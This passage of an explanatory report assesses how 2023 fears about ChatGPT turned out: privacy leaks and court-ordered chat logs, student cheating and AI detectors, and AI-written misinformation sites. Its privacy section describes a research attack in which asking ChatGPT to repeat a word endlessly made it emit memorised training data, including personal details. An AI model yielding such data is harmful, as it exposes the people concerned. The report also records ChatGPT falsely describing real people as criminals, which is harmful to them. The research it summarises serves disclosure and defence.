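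Databases also often don't identify the AI developer involved. Booth reports that the developer is unknown in more than a third of the incidents since 2023. Atherton told TIME that when a scam circulates on Facebook, the press names Facebook's owner, Meta, but rarely the tool that made the fake. Most entries about fake videos therefore can't confirm or rule out a worry about ChatGPT in particular.

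Some harms have no single event to report. Simon Mylius, who works on MIT's tracker, told TIME that privacy problems, the erosion of rights and disinformation look minor one incident at a time but add up to significant harm. Two of the five worries are almost entirely of this kind. Databases miss the student who cheats without getting caught and the job that a company decides not to advertise. Scoring those worries requires surveys, tests and payroll data.

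For the other three worries, the databases can often show that a harm happened and, if the scorer uses the incident date instead of the ID, roughly when. Scoring misinformation also requires figures on how many people saw it and whether it changed their minds, and scoring crime requires figures on losses. A short list of entries is no evidence that a harm faded, because it may only mean that nobody has searched the right newspapers yet.

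## Privacy and what happened to people's chats

Messages typed into ChatGPT go to OpenAI's servers, and in 2023 people worried about what could happen to them there. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, objected that OpenAI told people nothing about the data it collected and seemed to have no legal basis for training its models on it, according to the announcement reprinted in Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (2023). Employers feared that the chatbot would reveal their secrets to other customers. Wu, Duan and Ni (2023), in *Unveiling Security, Privacy, and Ethical Concerns of ChatGPT*, warned that nobody could rule out a leak of training data.

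These warnings described specific ways a private message might reach a stranger, though none included a number or a date. Most of those ways are documented.

### The bug of March 2023

On 20 March 2023 some ChatGPT users saw the titles of strangers' conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI took the service offline and, a few days later, explained the fault.

ChatGPT kept users' information in a temporary store called Redis to avoid querying its main database for every request. Its servers reached Redis through a shared pool of connections, each with one queue for requests and another for answers. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the answer stayed in the queue, and the next request on that connection, perhaps from a different person, received it instead. Usually the mismatch caused an error, but occasionally the leftover data was of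 the type the server expected, and the server displayed it. Early that morning, OpenAI had made a change that caused a spike in cancelled requests.

According to OpenAI, the same bug may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. The details included names, email and payment addresses, card expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers. OpenAI gave no head count but called the number of people whose data someone else actually saw "extremely low". Gupta, in *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026*, says about 440 Italians were affected, but this figure comes from a personal website and should be treated with some caution.

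The first leak came within four months of ChatGPT's launch. It was caused by a bug that any website with user accounts could have had, not by the AI.

### Samsung's source code

Engineers in Samsung's semiconductor division put company data into ChatGPT three times within 20 days of the company lifting an earlier ban, according to press reports summarised in Fox Business' *Samsung employees reportedly leaked sensitive info on ChatGPT by accident*. In one case, a worker asked the chatbot how to fix an error in some source code.

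Samsung banned such tools again on 1 May 2023. It warned staff in a memo that data on outside servers was hard to retrieve and delete, and could be shown to other users, The Japan Times (2023) reported. In an internal survey, 65% of respondents had called the tools a security risk. But neither report describes any of the code reaching another customer. The code leaked in the sense that Samsung lost control of it, which is a real loss for a chipmaker but a smaller one than Samsung feared.

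In June 2026 Samsung reversed course and made ChatGPT available to all its employees in Korea, according to OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026). It bought ChatGPT Enterprise, which has data protection and access controls that an engineer pasting code into the ordinary chatbot in 2023 did not have, so the reversal doesn't show that the company stopped worrying.

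### Italy's block, fine and lost appeal

On 11 April 2023 the Garante agreed to lift its block if OpenAI made a list of changes, but its investigation went on. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million on five grounds:

- It had not reported the March bug to the Garante.
- It had not identified a legal basis for training its models on personal data.
- Its privacy policy was inadequate.
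- It had no system for checking users' ages.
- It had not run the public information campaign that the Garante had ordered.

OpenAI called the fine "disproportionate", according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. It appealed, and on 18 March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the whole decision because the wrong country's regulator had made it.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has a "one-stop shop" rule. If a company has a single main office in the EU, the regulator in that country leads on any cross-border case. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian block, and the Irish regulator formally recognised it on 15 February 2024. The Garante had opened its penalty proceedings three weeks before that recognition, and argued that it could still punish violations completed before February 2024. The court disagreed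 and held that the case should have moved to Ireland because the Garante had not yet reached a final decision (Tribunale di Roma (2026)).

The judge never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the fine, since annulled, as the only final GDPR action of its kind in Europe. The Garante's case has not settled whether OpenAI may train on people's data without their agreement, more than three years after the Garante raised the question.

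### Whether the model repeats what it has read

The most distinctive fear of 2023 was that a model would learn a private message during training and later repeat it to a stranger. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed this kind of memorisation in ChatGPT.

The researchers asked the chatbot to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. After a few hundred repetitions it would sometimes stop and write something else. Most of this was nonsense, but a small part was copied from the training data. To find the copies, they collected nine terabytes of public web text and searched it for any run of at least 50 tokens (the word fragments that models process) that also appeared in the output. They chose 50 after checking how much recent news articles matched older text by chance. Apart from direct quotations, no match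 was longer than 25 tokens, so they doubled that.

With $200 of queries, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They also checked 15,000 outputs for personal details, and 16.9% contained real ones that the model had memorised, including an email signature with someone's contact information. They report only "dozens" of individuals, so many outputs presumably repeated the same people or contained minor details such as web addresses.

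ChatGPT had looked safe before the repeated-word trick. With ordinary prompts, only 0.02% of its output came from long copied passages, and the trick raised that rate about 150-fold. When Nasr and colleagues gave the chatbot the opening of a passage it was known to have memorised, it finished the passage correctly 3.5% of the time. A less chat-like sister model did so 75% of the time. OpenAI's training had made the chatbot less likely to recite memorised text but had not removed that text from the model. The researchers told OpenAI about the flaw in August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. The trick did not work on any other company's product they tested.

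The experiment could not have detected the leak people feared most, which was ChatGPT reciting a private conversation. The team identified memorised text by finding it on the public web, so they would have counted a recited chat as made up. The results show that the model could leak personal details from web pages, but leave open whether it could leak anyone's chats.

Other researchers doubt how much personal data models memorise at all. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that many earlier tests gave away the answer. If a prompt contains a person's name, a model can often guess the email address without having memorised it. For each test they therefore measured the cue:

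c = (longest run of characters shared by the prompt and the target) / (length of the target)

When the prompt had little text in common with the answer, recovery fell to near zero in all 32 languages tested. Many of the phone numbers that models had seemed to recall came from prompts that already contained a nearly identical number, such as the same office's fax line.

This is a good objection to tests that supply a name and ask for an address, but it does not apply to the ChatGPT result, because the word "poem" contains no clue to anyone's email address. Luo and colleagues also asked their models for lists of addresses without a cue and got very few real ones. But those were open models with at most 13 billion parameters, and Nasr and colleagues found that larger models output more of their training data.

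Proving a leak is also hard. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026), a note about books, defends the 50-token minimum, roughly 37 words, because shorter matches may be coincidence. That standard would miss most of the personal details a privacy regulator cares about, such as phone numbers, unless researchers check each one against a source, as Nasr and colleagues did.

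### Share links

The biggest exposure came from chatbots' share feature, which puts a snapshot of a conversation on a web page that anybody with the address can open. In the summer of 2025, thousands of shared ChatGPT conversations turned up in Google's results. Users had to opt in to this, and a notice warned them that the chats might appear in searches, according to Fortune (2025), but many evidently did not take in the warning. Morris (2025) reported that OpenAI removed the option and called it a "short-lived experiment".

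The first counts of ChatGPT conversations searchable on Google were around 4,500. A researcher then collected nearly 100,000, including what appeared to be confidentiality agreements, discussions of contracts and questions about failing relationships (404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*). The number rose because someone searched more thoroughly, as happened with the incident databases.

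Some ChatGPT conversations remained online after they were removed from Google's index. Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) found 110,000 of them in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* gives a total for several chatbots, which probably includes some of the same conversations.

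Other companies repeated the mistake. Google indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, some of them about medical and psychological problems. In July 2026 Reddit users found that one search phrase brought up a long list of shared conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Some contained names, home addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets, according to *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic replied that the links are "not guessable or discoverable unless people choose to share them themselves". That is true, but most people who send a link to one colleague don't think of it as publishing. The search phrase soon stopped working, but many of the pages stayed online for anyone who already had the address.

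A faulty ChatGPT page leaked some users' prompts by sending them to Google as searches. The prompts then appeared in Search Console, a tool that shows website owners which searches led to their pages (*Oddest ChatGPT leaks yet*).

### Chats in court

Hardly anyone in 2023 listed lawsuits among the privacy risks of chatbots. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement that December, and its lawyers wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced its articles. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted. According to the law firm Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, the court reasoned that even short-lived data can matter once a lawsuit begins.

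The order required OpenAI to keep chats even after users deleted them. It covered the free version and the ordinary paid plans, including temporary chats, VentureBeat reported. Enterprise and university customers were exempt, so a company on Samsung's present terms would still have had its chats deleted, while a person asking about a divorce on a $20 plan would not. The duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. The Times continued to demand a set of data from the months when that duty applied, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025).

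OpenAI then had to hand over chat logs. The newspapers had asked for 120 million conversations but accepted a sample of 20 million. In January 2026 Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order to produce the sample, rejecting OpenAI's argument that it would invade users' privacy (ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). In March Wang ordered the company to produce 88 million output logs as well (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

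By July the newspapers were asking the judge to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting other logs and hiding its ability to search them (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). They also allege that OpenAI had already built a store of about 78 million anonymised chats for its own checks, according to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*). If so, OpenAI was searching users' conversations for its own purposes while telling the court that a search would endanger their privacy.

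In the same litigation, Microsoft gave the other side's lawyers 8.2 million conversations that people had with its Copilot chatbot. Only 59,545 of them shared at least 16 words with the publishers' news content, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims*. Microsoft uses the figure to defend against the copyright claim. It also matters for privacy, because more than 99% of the conversations the lawyers received had no such overlap.

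Prosecutors also use the chats of particular people. In October 2025 US prosecutors charged a man with starting the fire that became the Palisades fire in Los Angeles, and cited his ChatGPT prompts. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York, Jed Rakoff, ruled that a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude were not protected the way conversations with a lawyer are. Altman has proposed an "AI privilege" that would give chats similar protection. Saved chats can also help the user's side, since families suing OpenAI over suicides have relied on them.

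### False statements about real people

In 2023 the Garante also complained that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people, a harm that can affect someone who has never used a chatbot.

In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection regulator on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as convicted of killing his own children. The answer gave his correct home town and number of children. In May 2025 a court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit by a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement, partly because the journalist who received the answer had not believed it. Nobody knows how many such false statements ChatGPT has made, since most of the people they describe never find out.

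### Did people stop minding?

| Route | Largest documented scale | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Bug of March 2023 | Payment details of 1.2% of subscribers active over nine hours | A few other users |
| Model reciting training data | Details of dozens of people, for $200 of queries | Anyone who knew the trick |
| Share links | Over 370,000 Grok chats and nearly 100,000 ChatGPT chats | Anyone with a search engine |
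| Copyright lawsuits | Orders for 20 million and 88 million ChatGPT logs; 8.2 million Copilot chats | Opposing lawyers |

Lawsuits exposed by far the most chat text, but few people read it, and OpenAI redacted its sample of 20 million chats so heavily that, according to the newspapers, the court called it unusable. Share links probably did the most harm, because they made whole conversations public, sometimes with names and addresses. In 2023, people had instead worried that the model itself would reveal what users told it.

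The worry may have faded because people got used to the risk, but their continued use of ChatGPT is poor evidence of that. User numbers kept climbing, Samsung came back, and people went on sharing chats after the Google episode made the news. However, most of the Samsung staff surveyed in 2023 thought the tools were risky while some of their colleagues were pasting code into them, and many people whose chats reached Google did not know this could happen.

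The case that exposure grew is stronger. People now tell chatbots things they would once have told a friend or a doctor, and ChatGPT's memory feature saves facts about users for later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that 28% of the memories stored for its participants contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 52% contained psychological information. Most (84%) were faithful to what the person had written. People who let researchers read their records may be less private than most, so the percentages could be lower for everyone else. Even so, a stolen or subpoenaed account now contains much more than it did in 2023.

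### Verdict

Private conversations did reach strangers, courts and police, but the harm was smaller than people feared. The known leaks cover a few hundred thousand chats among more than a billion users, and reports of actual loss to the people concerned are rare, leaving aside data thefts by criminals or AI agents. Nobody predicted a date that could be scored, but the first leak came within months and the largest in 2025. AI was seldom the direct cause, except where models reproduced memorised data or made false statements. A caching bug, a share button and a court order would have exposed any kind of record, and chatbots contributed by leading people to write so much down.

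The privacy worry therefore came true, but on a smaller scale than people feared. The narrower question of whether a model would recite one user's chats to another is unsettled, because the public experiments could not have detected it.

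## Plagiarism, cheating and learning

Less than a week after ChatGPT's release, The Atlantic published an essay by the novelist Stephen Marche under the headline "The College Essay Is Dead". New York City officials cited harm to learning as a main reason for banning ChatGPT in schools, though any student with a phone could get round the ban. When David Banks, the city's schools chancellor, lifted the ban, he attributed the original decision to "knee-jerk fear".

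*ChatGPT in education* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2023) collected 247,484 tweets on the subject from the chatbot's first four months. Most were neutral or favourable. The paper sorted the 70,318 negative ones into five groups of worries, including academic integrity and the effect on learning and skills. Hardly anyone said how bad either problem would get, or by when. A fair test of "the essay is dead" is whether a university can still treat an unsupervised essay as proof of what the student can do.

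### How many students use it

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked US teenagers every year about using AI for schoolwork. *Teen use of ChatGPT for schoolwork doubles* (2025) reports that 13% had used ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023 and 26% in 2024. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 54% had used a chatbot for schoolwork by autumn 2025, though part of that rise comes from Pew now asking about all chatbots instead of only ChatGPT. One teenager in ten did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, and 45% had never used one for school.

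Generative AI use spread further and faster among British undergraduates. The Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank, polls about a thousand of them for each edition of its survey. The figures below come from *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025) and *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026).

| How students used AI for assessed work | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
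|---|---|---|---|
| In any way | 53% | 88% | 94% |
| To write text that they then edited | 13% | 25% | 25% |
| To write text that they put in directly | 3% | 8% | 12% |

HEPI changed polling companies after the 2024 edition, which may explain some of the first jump. The top row is a poor measure of cheating because students most often use AI to explain concepts, and some courses now require them to use it. The bottom row comes closest to what people feared in 2022. That figure has quadrupled in two years, and 15% of students now think the practice is acceptable.

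Stanford researchers had been surveying American high-school students about cheating since before ChatGPT. In those earlier surveys, 60% to 70% admitted to some form of it in the previous month, and in spring 2023 the figure was about the same or slightly lower. That is good evidence against a sudden rise in cheating, but it covers only the first months, when few teenagers used the chatbot for school. The result may also mean that students who used to copy from a friend had begun to ask a chatbot. Teenagers surveyed by Pew think cheating with chatbots is common now, with 59% saying that students at their school do it at least somewhat often. People tend to be more candid about their classmates than about themselves, though they also know less about what their classmates do.

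The best measure of behaviour comes from admissions essays. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran 7,462 applications to an American master's programme through GPTZero, a commercial detector. The programme had banned generative AI from 2023, and applicants signed a statement that they had complied. In the three application rounds before ChatGPT could have had much effect, the detector flagged almost nobody. In the 2025 round it flagged 56% of applicants (69% of international applicants and 39% of Americans) for at least one essay written mainly by AI. This is strong evidence that many applicants broke their promise, though an admissions essay is not coursework and applicants to one competitive programme may not be typical.

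### Why the counts disagree

Official cheating figures are far smaller. Through freedom of information requests to British universities, the Guardian counted nearly 7,000 proven cases involving AI in 2023–24. That was 5.1 for every 1,000 students, up from 1.6 the year before, and early figures for 2024–25 suggested about 7.5. Proven cases of ordinary plagiarism were projected to fall from 15.2 per 1,000 in 2023–24 to 8.5 in 2024–25.

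Adding these up gives about 20 cases per 1,000 students in 2023–24 and 16 in 2024–25, a fall in the same year that HEPI's figure for AI use rose from 53% to 88%. It is more likely that staff caught fewer cheats than that students became more honest. HEPI's 2024 survey also suggests that many cases go undetected, since 30 in every 1,000 students admitted to putting AI text directly into assessed work, about six times the rate of proven AI cases.

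Universities also differ widely in how they record cheating, so their case counts don't show whose students cheat more. Times Higher Education's *Student AI cheating cases soar at UK universities* (2024) gives figures for the Russell Group, 24 research-heavy universities. Suspected cases rose from 6 to 92 in a year at Sheffield and from 36 to 130 at Glasgow, while Queen's University Belfast reported none in either year. Southampton kept no count of suspected cases.

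Surveys, proven cases and detector flags measure different things. Survey results depend on how candid students are and what they regard as cheating. The number of proven cases depends on whether markers grow suspicious, find evidence and think a hearing is worth the time, so it can rise because a university started looking. Detector flags depend on the software and its settings, and can include students who broke no course rules. Surveys and flags are better guides to the amount of AI use than proven cases, which mainly show how much of it universities can punish.

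### How detectors work and fail

The early detectors measured how predictable a text is. A language model gives any passage of n words a probability, and its perplexity is

perplexity = p(x₁, …, xₙ)^(−1/n)

If the model gives every word a one-in-four chance, the perplexity is 4. Since chatbots pick likely words, their writing tends to have low perplexity, and a detector can treat a low score as a sign of AI. But plain human writing is predictable too, so a detector can mistake it for AI writing.

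OpenAI released its own detector in January 2023. In OpenAI's tests, it caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly labelled 9% of human text as AI-written. OpenAI withdrew it in July because it was not accurate enough.

That spring a Stanford team ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English exam. On average the detectors flagged 61% of them as AI-written, against about 5% of essays by American eighth-graders. The likely reason is that people writing in a second language use a smaller vocabulary. When the researchers used ChatGPT to enrich the essays' vocabulary, the share falsely flagged fell to about 12%.

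*Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026) still uses the 61% figure as evidence against detectors in general, but the figure describes software from early 2023. Newer detectors are trained on large collections of human and AI text, and they rarely flag human writing as AI. Isley and colleagues looked for extra false flags among non-native speakers and found none. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), GPTZero and Pangram both classified all 200 human texts correctly, though with a sample that size the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) ran Pangram on 5,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT, and it flagged one.

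Detectors' weakness is now that they miss AI text. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 language models rewrite 4,000 abstracts, trained detectors on the rewrites by each company's older models, and set them to wrongly flag 1% of human abstracts. The detectors caught more than 85% of the rewrites by most new models. But they caught only 27% of those by GPT-5 before they had been trained on its rewrites, and 4% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model whose vocabulary differs sharply from its predecessors'. Pangram also missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

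More training did not solve the problem. All 23 specialised detectors run together caught nearly everything but flagged 12% of the human abstracts. A single detector trained on all the models kept false flags below 1% but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. A university that buys a detector therefore has to trade off accusing innocent students against missing guilty ones, and the balance can change whenever a company releases a model.

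*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that newer detectors made no false flags on abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but flagged between 38% and 80% of human abstracts that AI had only lightly edited. Whether those flags are errors depends on a course's rules, and they would be false accusations if students were allowed to tidy their grammar with AI.

Even a good detector produces some wrong flags, and their share depends on how common cheating is. If a fraction π of essays is AI-written, the detector catches a share t of those, and it wrongly flags a share f of human essays, then

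P(AI-written, given a flag) = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

If 10% of essays are AI-written and a detector catches 90% of them, a false-flag rate of 1% means that about one in eleven flagged essays would be honest work. At Pangram's measured rate of 0.02%, it would be about one in 500. At the 61% rate that the Stanford team found for non-native speakers in 2023, it would be six in seven.

Human markers are not much of a fallback. At the University of Reading, researchers submitted GPT-4's answers to take-home psychology exams under the names of 33 invented students, without telling the markers, who raised no concern about 94% of the answers. The invented students' marks averaged half a grade boundary above those of real students, though they were lower in a final-year module. Isley and colleagues did ask admissions officers to look for AI, and the officers could pick the AI-written essay out of a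 random pair about 70% of the time, taking GPTZero's labels as correct. That is well above chance, but not accurate enough to justify taking away someone's degree.

### AI text in research papers

Students' teachers use the same tools. Researchers who want to know how much of the scientific literature contains AI-written text can avoid judging individual papers, because they can count words across thousands at once. Chatbots overuse certain words, "delve" being the famous one. Suppose such a word appears in a share h of abstracts written without AI and a share a of those written with it. If it now appears in a share m of all abstracts, the fraction α that used AI follows from

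m = (1 − α)h + αa, so α = (m − h) / (a − h)

If the shares are h = 1%, a = 11% and m = 3%, then α is 20%. In practice, researchers base the estimate on many words. One such estimate, which Nakajima and Mizuno cite, is that AI had written or modified up to 22% of the text in computer science papers by September 2024.

Another team made a more cautious estimate by projecting each word's frequency from the years before ChatGPT and treating the excess as a sign of AI, much as epidemiologists estimate deaths from excess mortality. It estimated that AI was used in at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024, and in about 40% for some combinations of country and field. The method gives a lower bound because an abstract polished by AI may contain none of the telltale words.

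Neither figure measures misconduct. Many journals allow authors to polish their English with AI if they disclose it, and a polished abstract is a much smaller problem than an invented citation. Still, some organisers have started to punish individual authors. According to Nakajima and Mizuno, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, used Pangram to screen one category of submissions in 2026 and rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review. Pangram rarely flagged human abstracts, so most of those rejections probably did involve AI. Other authors may have escaped detection because they used a newer model.

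### Universities give up on catching cheats

Many universities have switched their detectors off. Vanderbilt University did so in August 2023, after calculating that a 1% error rate would have mislabelled about 750 of the 75,000 papers it had checked in a year. Washington State University followed in February 2026. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026), which draws on the university's memo, reports that the detector checked nearly 150,000 assignments in one term and that the university estimated almost 1,500 flags were false. That estimate assumes every assignment was human-written, so the true number was probably lower. The hearing results are more telling, because a third of the AI cases that reached the university's hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in "not responsible" when the flag was the only evidence.

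*Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (Chopra, 2026) describes a wider American retreat from AI detectors, and *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools* (Mashabane, 2026) reports that South African universities have also dropped or downgraded them. In Britain, Newcastle and Westminster joined Southampton in deciding not to renew contracts with Turnitin, the best-known plagiarism checker (Luckhurst, 2026, *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount*). Turnitin became known for matching essays against existing sources, and a chatbot's essay usually has no source to match.

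Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026), a review of procedures at 140 universities, found that universities increasingly rely on students' declarations, oral examinations and admissions of guilt. A system that depends on admissions will tend to punish students who own up. It also leaves honest students nervous. In HEPI's latest survey, 42% said the risk of being accused of cheating made them less likely to use AI, down from 53%, and one wrote of avoiding certain words in essays in case they looked like AI.

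The alternative is to change the assessment, which universities were slow to do. In 2024 Phil Newton, a neuroscientist at Swansea University, asked every British university about its exams, and found that 78% set remote online exams but only 10% supervised them online (凤凰网's *高校AI作弊泛滥成灾！线上考试形同虚设，学位含金量大跳水* (2026)). In November 2026 England's university regulator, the Office for Students, published *Making AI work for students* (2026), based on research with more than 300 students and staff. The regulator concluded that students could frequently use AI to complete unsupervised work to a high standard without having the knowledge the work was meant to test, and recommended secure assessments such as closed-book exams and presentations.

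*Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026) describes the University of Bath's "two lane" model, in which each assessment either takes place in a closed, AI-free room or assumes that students will use AI. In HEPI's survey, 65% of students said that assessment had changed a lot because of AI, up from 56% a year earlier. Exam halls do not fully prevent cheating, though. Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) reports a New Zealand case of cheating with smart glasses, which one expert called the tip of the iceberg.

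### What AI does to learning

A supervised exam can protect the value of a degree, but it doesn't help a student who has learned less. Several controlled trials have tested whether AI reduces learning.

The clearest warning comes from an experiment at a high school in Turkey. Researchers from the University of Pennsylvania and their colleagues randomly assigned the classes of nearly a thousand students to practise mathematics with textbooks and notes, with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, or with a tutoring version of the chatbot. Teachers supplied the tutoring version with solutions and common mistakes, and the researchers instructed it to give hints and withhold the answer. During practice, the chatbot group scored 48% higher than the textbook group, and the tutoring group 127% higher. On a later exam without AI, the tutoring group did about as well as the textbook group, and the chatbot group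 scored 17% lower.

So the hints removed the damage, but the extra success in practice produced no measurable gain in the exam. The students with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less. Similarly, in a comparison of medical students that Stephenson and Armstrong describe, those who worked through virtual patients with an AI tool and no feedback made the worst diagnoses but were the most confident. Those who had both the tool and feedback from lecturers did best.

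Adults may also learn less when they use AI. In an experiment by Anthropic, 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar code library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations, which is large for a study of learning. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who had it write the code.

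Students learned more with AI in other trials. At Harvard, 194 physics students learned one topic at home with an AI tutor and another in a class built around group problem-solving, with the order swapped for half of them. They learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time, an effect of 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations. Physics teachers had designed the tutor step by step, and the test came straight after the lesson, so the result applies to a carefully designed tutor over a week or two. In Nigeria, a World Bank team ran six weeks of after-school lessons in which teachers guided pupils through work with a chatbot. Scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, but the comparison group got no extra lessons, so some of the gain probably came from the additional teaching time.

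These results conflict less than they seem to. Students learned less when the software did the work that was supposed to teach them, and learned as much or more when it was designed to make them do that work themselves. Most students use the general chatbot, and their incentives don't favor learning. Fleming and Harrison-Graves heard from students who felt pressure to use AI even when they doubted it would help them learn, because it saved time or seemed the safest way to get a good grade.

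None of these trials followed students for a whole school year. Falling national test scores can't be used to measure the longer-term effect either, because American scores began to slip nearly a decade before ChatGPT. Nobody knows how much learning a generation of students has lost, or whether students who use AI mainly to explain things have gained.

Even so, educators' attention has shifted from cheating to learning. *Maryland campuses grapple with cheating as AI reshapes college life* (Wolfe, 2026) reports that some professors feared reliance on chatbots was damaging students' ability to learn. They have good reason to worry about that more than cheating. A university can solve much of its cheating problem by supervising exams in person, though this has drawbacks, while a student who never learned to build an argument will still lack that skill at work. The two harms also reinforce each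 other, because easy cheating gives students less reason to study.

### Verdict

Many students handed in AI-written work, about as many as people feared. The claim that "the essay is dead" went too far, because universities still set essays, though the English regulator no longer trusts unsupervised work by default. The cheating also began about when people predicted. GPTZero was already flagging applicants in 2023, the first admissions round after ChatGPT's release, and two years later nearly all British undergraduates were using AI. No survey shows that AI raised the total amount of cheating, and some AI cheating replaced copying and other older methods.

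The worry about cheating came true, but the worry about learning has become the larger one. That worry is still unsettled, because the trials show that a plain chatbot can reduce what students learn, but nobody has measured the loss across whole school systems.

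## How much AI misinformation was made and seen

In February 2023 Gordon Crovitz, one of the heads of NewsGuard, which sells credibility ratings of news sites, told The New York Times that ChatGPT would be the most powerful tool for spreading misinformation the internet had ever had. Many people agreed. Convincing false articles now cost almost nothing to make, so they expected so many that true ones would be hard to find.

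A false story does harm only if someone makes and distributes it and people see and believe it. Generative AI clearly made false stories easier to produce. Most of the disagreement about AI misinformation is over whether the technology also changed what people saw. Evidence about belief comes mainly from persuasion experiments.

### The forecast of 90%

In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT appeared, the innovation lab of Europol, the EU's police agency, published a report on deepfakes. In *Experts*, Harrison quoted its warning that by 2026 "as much as 90 percent" of online material "may be synthetically generated". The 90 percent figure became the best-known number in the debate.

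Europol attributed the estimate to unnamed experts and showed no calculation. A September 2022 blog post, *We’re all dinosaurs and the asteroid is already in sight*, noted that the report drew on other books and articles. The estimate seems to come from a 2020 book on deepfakes by the writer Nina Schick, who gave Yahoo Finance the same 90% figure in January 2023, with 2025 as the date.

People dropped the context of Europol's number as they repeated it. The forecast covered all media that AI had generated or manipulated, not just misinformation, and Europol wrote that people make most synthetic media for games or to improve services or the quality of life. By July 2023, *Less is more, but it's already all 'too much'* (Kahlert, 2023) described a "new Europol report" about all content on the internet.

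Nobody can score this forecast, because "may" and "as much as" fit any outcome up to 90%, and nobody can count all online content, which would include every comment and photo. The closest available counts are of websites and articles.

### AI-written news sites

NewsGuard began counting news sites written mostly by AI in the spring of 2023. It found 49 in seven languages, some of which published hundreds of articles a day, according to iTnews' *AI powering clickbait news sites*. Within weeks the count had reached 125, MediaPost reported. The Decoder later reported nearly 1,000 sites in 16 languages. NewsGuard has since identified 3,006, more than twice as many as a year earlier, and says it is finding another 300 to 500 a month.

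For NewsGuard's first count, analysts searched for phrases that chatbots often produce, then used text classification to confirm that AI had written most or all of the site, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. That approach catches sites whose owners carelessly leave a chatbot's error messages in their articles. NewsGuard now scans sites with the detector Pangram, and analysts remove the false positives. To qualify, a site must look to an average reader like the work of human journalists and must publish a substantial amount of AI text without significant human oversight, which excludes newspapers whose editors check AI drafts.

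If the total doubled in a year, NewsGuard added at least 1,500 sites, or about 125 a month. The current pace is two to four times that. The published figures don't show whether the sites are multiplying faster or the new software is finding more of them.

Most of these sites exist to earn money from automatically placed ads. Their owners want clicks, whether from a false report of a celebrity's death or from a recipe. The Decoder reports that well-known brands unintentionally help fund them. Some sites may also borrow the credibility of real newspapers. In November 2026, Billy Penn, a Philadelphia news outlet, reported that author pages on one New Jersey site credited at least three journalists with stories they had not written.

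### Half of new articles

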